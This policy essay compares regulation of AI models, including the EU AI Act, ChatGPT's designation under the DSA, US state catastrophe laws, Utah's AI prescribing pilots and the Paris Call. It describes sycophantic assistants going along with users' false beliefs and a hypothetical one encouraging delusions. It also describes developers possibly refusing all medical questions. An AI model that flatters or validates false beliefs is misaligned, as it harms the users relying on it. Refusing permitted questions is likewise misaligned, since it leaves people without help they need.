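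Developers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show that it complies in some other way.

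In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and the proposal would have delayed them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It didn't change the date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models.

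### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that ChatGPT was designated for these duties on 31 August 2026, the first AI chatbot to be included. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

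The DSA now requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, give regulators and researchers access to data, and pay for an independent audit every year. Its rules on auditors are stricter than the White House Accord's. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information. Companies on the first DSA list had about a year to complete their first audit and three more months to publish it. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's first audit report in early 2028.

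This law may become the most useful of these laws for ordinary users, because companies must assess risks that include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Sycophancy is much closer to these harms than to any definition of a catastrophe.

But the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the duties apply to its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the Commission will have to settle many questions as it supervises the company. A man who asks ChatGPT for a clinic's opening hours is searching, but he probably isn't if he then spends four hours telling it that his neighbours are spying on him. If OpenAI's auditors examined only searches, they would miss the kind of conversation that has done the most harm.

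The EU's fines are also on a different scale from those in the US. The table compares the maximum fine under four of these laws for two imaginary companies.

| Law | Maximum fine | Company with $1 billion in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
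| AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher | $30 million | $1.5 billion |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | $60 million | $3 billion |

Suppose a safety test would delay a launch by a week and cost the larger company $100 million in sales. Even if California were certain to discover that the company had skipped the test, a fine of $1 million wouldn't make the delay worthwhile. The AI Act's maximum fine would do so if the chance of being caught and fully fined were above

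100 / 1,500 ≈ 7%

Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. The American laws depend more on embarrassment, since a finding that a company broke its own safety framework would make headlines and could help people suing it.

### Harm that no catastrophe law covers

The three state laws mainly address disasters. Bot Mutiny quotes New York's definition of a catastrophic risk, which uses the same casualty and damage threshold as Anthropic's draft and applies it to a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight.

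Suppose an update leads an assistant to encourage delusions, which contributes to serious injuries to 800 people, each in a separate conversation. The injuries wouldn't meet the threshold of 50, because it applies to a single incident and each incident here has one victim. Even if all 800 people had been hurt in one incident, it wouldn't qualify, because encouraging a delusion isn't on the list of causes.

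The thresholds for computing power and revenue leave out some companies altogether. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

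A model trained with about a sixteenth of the computing power set as the threshold in California and New York can hold a fluent, affectionate conversation with a 14-year-old. That amount is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Computing power is a sensible measure of whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but a poor measure of whether a companion app is good for teenagers.

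Companion chatbots therefore fall mostly under older laws. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry that covers Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked the companies how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with the personal information that people share. Several of these questions are about conflicts of interest that SB 53 does not cover.

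The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies have to answer, but the FTC can't use the inquiry alone to change a chatbot or compensate a family. If it finds that a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, it has to bring a separate case, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. Even in that case, the FTC can usually fine the company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

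Regulators can also use privacy law against some of the same products. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the app had no effective way to check users' ages. But privacy regulators can deal with a chatbot's bad advice only indirectly. Product liability law covers the advice itself, as in the suits against OpenAI, but only after someone has been hurt and can prove the cause.

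As passed in 2025, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each. If 10,000 people won, the company would owe at least $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. Because the law covers a type of product, it applies even to small companies with small models.

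### The case against more law

One objection to these laws is that the cost of complying could help the largest companies outgrow their rivals. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The revenue thresholds are meant to prevent this by exempting start-ups, but they also exempt small companies with risky products. Counting users, as the DSA does, would often work better for everyday harms, because the number of people a product could hurt depends more on how many use it than on its revenue. A threshold well below the DSA's 45 million users would cover popular companion apps while still exempting new ones.

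A stronger objection is that legislation is too slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models more than five years later. The American Enterprise Institute concludes that lawmakers should start with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is persuasive for technical standards, since a test written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028. But some duties would stay relevant as models change, such as a requirement that developers record testers' objections before each launch.

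Critics also worry about capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. SB 53 gives them some evidence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, and the state's analysis shows that legislators lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes also narrowed the group of employees the law protects when they report dangers. Experts also move between industry and government. Since working on Ziosi's report, one co-author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

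These are good reasons to distrust a weak law, but the industry can shape voluntary promises even more easily. The companies helped write the White House Accord, and the year before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. That doesn't prove the donation affected the terms, but it does make it unwise to rely on one administration to police the companies that signed. Attorneys general, courts and regulators in several places are harder to capture, because a company would have to win over all of them.

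However, the same arrangement creates overlapping requirements. After one serious incident, a developer may have to report to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, on different forms and to officials who may disagree about what counts as a serious incident. More rules keep coming. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers another round of bills that California's governor had to sign or veto by 30 September.

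So far, the burden looks manageable for companies of this size, because the states copied many of each other's definitions and a developer can usually satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use. A developer could then file a single report to cover every state that accepted the same form.

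Congress could also solve the problem with a single national standard, which is the best argument for the kind of law Anthropic wants. Whether users would gain depends on whether states could add their own requirements. If they could, companies would still face some differences between states, but Illinois could keep its audits. If they couldn't, users would lose those audits unless Congress required equally good ones, and they would have to wait for Congress to act again whenever an unexpected harm appeared.

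## Should the same guidelines hold across health, education, finance and other sectors?

The state laws on frontier AI apply to developers based on their revenue and computing power, whereas the rules on professional advice depend on the field. In a single day, a woman might ask the same assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood pressure tablets and whether to move her savings. It might also help her answer a letter from her landlord, help her son with algebra, and talk with her when she is lonely.

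A pharmacist, a lawyer, a teacher and a financial adviser must each follow their own profession's rules, and most could lose a licence for breaking them. No regulator supervises an AI assistant in all these roles. Some questions also involve several professions at once. Suppose a woman who has lost her job asks an assistant whether to stop taking her antidepressants so that she can pay the rent. Advice that considered only her budget could put her in hospital, because stopping suddenly may be dangerous. It could also miss that she may be entitled to cheaper medicine and that her landlord may have to give her more time to pay.

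### Two meanings of "multi-sectoral"

Multi-sectoral guidelines are rules of conduct meant to apply across fields such as health, education and finance. People also use the term for guidelines that government, industry, researchers and civil society draft together. Many documents fit both descriptions, but a government could write rules for every field on its own, and doctors, patients and companies could together write rules only for medicine.

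The main argument for rules that cover every field is that the same model answers questions in all of them, so a fault in the model can appear anywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from a Stanford University institute, describes a test in which models handled false statements well when these were presented as another person's beliefs, but much worse when they were presented as the user's. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. GPT-4o is now old, but any model with this fault could go along with a patient's mistake about a drug, an investor's about tax or a pupil's about history. Regulators for health, finance and education would each see part of the problem, and only the developer could fix it.

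However, what counts as good help varies by field. A lawyer who gives a client the answer has done the job, but a tutor who does the same for a pupil may have failed. A financial adviser may let an informed client take a large risk, but a pharmacist shouldn't hand over ten times the normal dose because a customer insists. Stanford HAI also reports that training a model to protect privacy can make it less fair, and that making it safer can make it less accurate. There is no agreed way to settle these trade-offs, and the right balance may differ between a bank and a clinic.

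The case for drafting guidelines together is that each group knows something the others don't. Developers know how they trained the model, but a teacher is more likely to notice that pupils have stopped attempting the problems. Joint drafting also makes it harder for one group to write rules that suit only itself. But people with opposing interests agree most easily on vague wording, and a large company can send more paid staff to meetings than a patients' group can.

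### What the main documents require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions for companies to carry out: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the system could do harm), measure (assess that risk) and manage (act on it). In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. One of those risks includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement, so the profile deals with flattering assistants more directly than the state laws on catastrophes do. But the profile is voluntary, so a company can choose the actions that suit it and doesn't have to show anyone the result.

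Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The certifier checks whether a company has a working management system for AI, with a policy, people in charge, assessments of how its AI could affect people, and internal audits. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks in between. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. In the survey reported by Stanford HAI, 36% of organisations said the standard had shaped their responsible AI practices, compared with 33% for NIST's framework and 60% for the EU's general privacy law.

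The G7 group of large advanced economies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through its Hiroshima process. Since 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published companies' answers to the same questions about how they follow the code. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic took part in the first round. The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, but they are still useful because readers can see which company avoided a question and compare a dated answer with what the company does later.

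The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, covers only health and is much more demanding. It recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve these models for use in health care. It also recommends that, after a large-scale release, independent auditors publish results by type of user, such as age or disability. These audits would reveal when a model works well for most patients but badly for those over 80, which an average can hide.

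The World Health Organization also wants developers to design models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy those tasks need. That is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which has no defined task. If ChatGPT is not a health product, as OpenAI could argue, a health guideline would not cover an assistant that gives far more medical advice than most health products.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on AI risks with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories of the resulting Paris Call as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety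 and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI.

The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta each have an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

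The most useful promise is to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. Outsiders could then compare models without reconciling different tests. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down models during training and internal use, when the power to block a release does not help. But the Call has no deadlines, so nobody can say that a signer is late.

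The wording on outside testing is even weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allowed no outside tests could say that none had been appropriate.

The Call is multi-sectoral mainly in who took part. It concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and does not mention health, education or finance. It may therefore help prevent a disaster, but it offers little to someone asking an assistant about ibuprofen. Four civil society groups joined on the first day: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. They know a lot about AI risk or international policy, but none represents patients, pupils or bank customers.

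### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah, by contrast, has written rules that cover only one company and one skin condition. In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system uses photographs of the face and answers to structured questions, and can prescribe only approved topical treatments.

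In a Utah pilot of AI prescribing, physician supervision loosens in stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers the state's prescribing pilots in general, describes supervision that is stricter than this at first and looser later. Two independent physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and finally monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

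To advance, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the patient or pass the case to a person. It makes sense to measure these separately because five disagreements in 100 could all be about which of two similar creams to use, or one could involve giving a pregnant woman a drug she should avoid.

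A hundred patients are too few to establish the 95% reliably. Suppose physicians would agree with the AI only 93% of the time in the long run. The chance of five or fewer disagreements among 100 patients is

Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.29, for *k* from 0 to 5

With 300 patients and the same 95% requirement, the chance falls to about 0.10. The state says it wants "hundreds of cases" before a pilot advances, which is the right standard if the state keeps to it. Nolla itself reports agreement on more than 96% of recommendations, which is so close to the 95% requirement that the number of cases behind it matters.

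Physicians' agreement with the AI is only an indirect measure of what patients care about, whether the treatment is safe and works. Physicians who see the AI's suggestion first may also approve a choice they wouldn't have made themselves. An earlier Utah pilot with a company called Doctronic offered a better comparison. Early data from the state showed that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

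Sampling works for acne because most mistakes do limited harm. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a certain mistake in one of every 200, five patients a month are affected. A 10% sample misses the mistake in a given month with probability

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

After six months, the chance that reviewers have never seen the problem is about 5%, but by then it has reached 30 people. That may be acceptable if the result is a rash, but it would not be for a drug that prevents blood clots.

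The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI's output causes. Nolla may not sell patients' data, and it must label any product ads it shows them and disclose any sponsorship. The company must report a severe incident within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to checking every prescription.

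### Who knows enough to supervise it?

The Doctronic pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) notes that the pilot was planned to cover almost 200 drugs, including some that prevent clots. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected in Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires "judgment, context, and accountability".

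In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a prescription renewal met the standard of care.

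The state kept the pilot going but has since changed its terms. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. The new threshold is an improvement, because 250 correct renewals of a cholesterol drug are hardly evidence about a blood thinner. People without medical training could easily have overlooked the difference.

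Utah addresses Whyte's point about accountability by requiring a licensed physician's name on every prescription and insurance that covers the AI, so an injured patient has someone to pursue a claim against. But once the system issues prescriptions itself, the named physician may not see a prescription until after it is issued. Utah also can relax only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

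### What a general assistant would have to show

Nolla's system must turn away anyone under 18, although acne is especially common among teenagers. A 16-year-old can instead send a photo to ChatGPT, which is less closely supervised and has no comparable conditions, and ask which cream to buy. ChatGPT can't write a prescription, but some acne treatments don't need one, and its answer may determine whether the teenager sees a doctor.

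Utah's first stage would be impossible for an assistant of that size. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users ask one medical question each week, and a physician needs two minutes to check an answer. The work would take

12,000,000 × 2 / 60 = 400,000 hours a week

or 10,000 physicians working 40 hours each, and the users would have to wait.

A developer could still produce evidence like Utah's without approving each answer. Clinicians could run 1,000 test conversations in which a pregnant user asks about acne but mentions the pregnancy only if asked. The developer would publish how often the assistant recommended an unsuitable treatment, and repeat the test for every new model. Clinicians could also review real conversations with users' consent. The developer would need separate results for different kinds of question, as with Doctronic's groups of drugs, because good advice about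 skin problems is weak evidence that the assistant will give the right dose for a child.

Not every answer about health needs to be treated this way. An assistant that explains what an acne drug does is giving general information, much as a library book does. But when it uses a photo to tell a particular person which drug to use, it does roughly what Nolla's system does, so it is reasonable to expect similar evidence. The line will sometimes be unclear, but regulators already have to distinguish general information from personal advice in fields such as finance.

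The best objection to strict requirements is that they could make developers block medical questions altogether. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, about one in three Americans live in places with too little health care, and a person there may be choosing between an assistant and no advice. The test should therefore compare the assistant with what its users would otherwise do, not only with a dermatologist. It should also count refusals, so that a developer can't get a perfect score with an assistant that refuses every question.

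Some rules can be the same in every field. Flattery, hidden payments for recommendations, misuse of private conversations and unannounced changes to the model can hurt a patient, an investor or a pupil, and the developer controls all four practices. Specialists in each field should decide which mistakes are dangerous and how many to tolerate. Utah already combines general and specialist oversight, because its AI office can't relax a rule unless the agency responsible for the field also agrees. A general AI regulator would have to take the lead on questions that no single profession covers, like the one about rent and antidepressants.

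### Can a company fail?

Manzini and colleagues note that frameworks for trustworthy AI commonly rest on a few ethical principles, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. No company would publicly reject these principles. They can also conflict, as when a user wants to stop taking a medicine, and a company can then defend almost any answer by choosing the principle that supports it. Critics are right that guidelines this general are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them, but some guidelines are much more specific than others.

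| Document | Who checks the developer | How the developer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Nobody routinely | No formal way |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier the company hires | It is refused a certificate or loses it |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Anyone who reads the answers | It doesn't report, or someone disproves an answer |
| World Health Organization guidance | A health regulator, if a government adopts the guidance | The regulator refuses approval |
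| Paris Call | No dedicated body | No formal way |
| Utah's agreement with Nolla | Two state agencies and outside auditors | It misses a benchmark or breaks the terms, and the state can end the pilot |

A voluntary guideline can become stricter when a law refers to it. In Texas, for example, a company that substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile may be able to use that in its defence if the state sues it. A court may then have to decide what compliance means, which NIST left open.

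Another complaint is that companies shape the rules. They signed the Paris Call, their experts sit on standards committees, and an applicant in Utah can propose its own safety benchmarks. Excluding companies entirely would be a mistake, because regulators need to know what a model can do. It matters more whether someone else can reject what they propose. In Utah, the AI office and the licensing agency must approve the benchmarks, and they publish the agreement. Under the Paris Call, no one has comparable power over the hedged promise on outside testing.

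A certificate also attests to a company's process, not its results. Suppose one certified company tolerates one dangerous answer per 1,000 medical questions, and another tolerates one per 100. Both could follow their own procedures perfectly, and their certificates would look the same. But if each receives 10 million such questions a week, the first gives 10,000 dangerous answers and the second gives 100,000. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

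A good process still matters because test results go out of date when the company replaces the model. A buyer could reasonably ask for both a certificate and test results, and treat the certificate as evidence about the company and the results as evidence about the product.

### What the Global Network Initiative's assessments show

Companies and their critics have already tried overseeing technology firms together. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Every few years, independent assessors review each company's policies, interview its staff and examine how it handled real demands. The initiative's board, on which companies hold about half the seats, then decides whether the company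 is making good-faith efforts to keep those promises and is improving.

For more than a decade, companies have let outsiders examine some of their most sensitive decisions, and competitors have sat on the board that discusses the results, so AI developers can't plausibly argue that such an arrangement is impossible.

In the 2018–2019 round, the board assessed 11 companies and found that all 11 were making good-faith efforts. They may all have deserved that finding, since companies that expect to fail probably don't join. But good faith is an easy standard to meet, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from 11 identical findings about which company protected its users best.

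The access also had limits that the companies didn't control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in 2013, after leaks about US surveillance showed that member companies couldn't tell other members about important government demands. AI auditors could face the same problem if a government classifies a developer's findings.

The narrow scope could mislead users too. The board found Facebook compliant in 2016. Two years later, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The assessors may not have missed anything, because they were examining how Facebook dealt with governments, not how it shared data with app makers. But a user who took the finding as a sign that Facebook was careful with personal data would have been wrong.

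A similar body for AI assistants could avoid some of these weaknesses by publishing what the assessors told each company to change and whether the company did so by an agreed date. Members from outside the industry should be able to publish a dissent. They should include people from the fields where assistants give advice, and these people should have the right to demand a test. A patients' group could then insist on testing the 1,000 conversations about acne and pregnancy, even if every company on the board preferred to keep to general principles.
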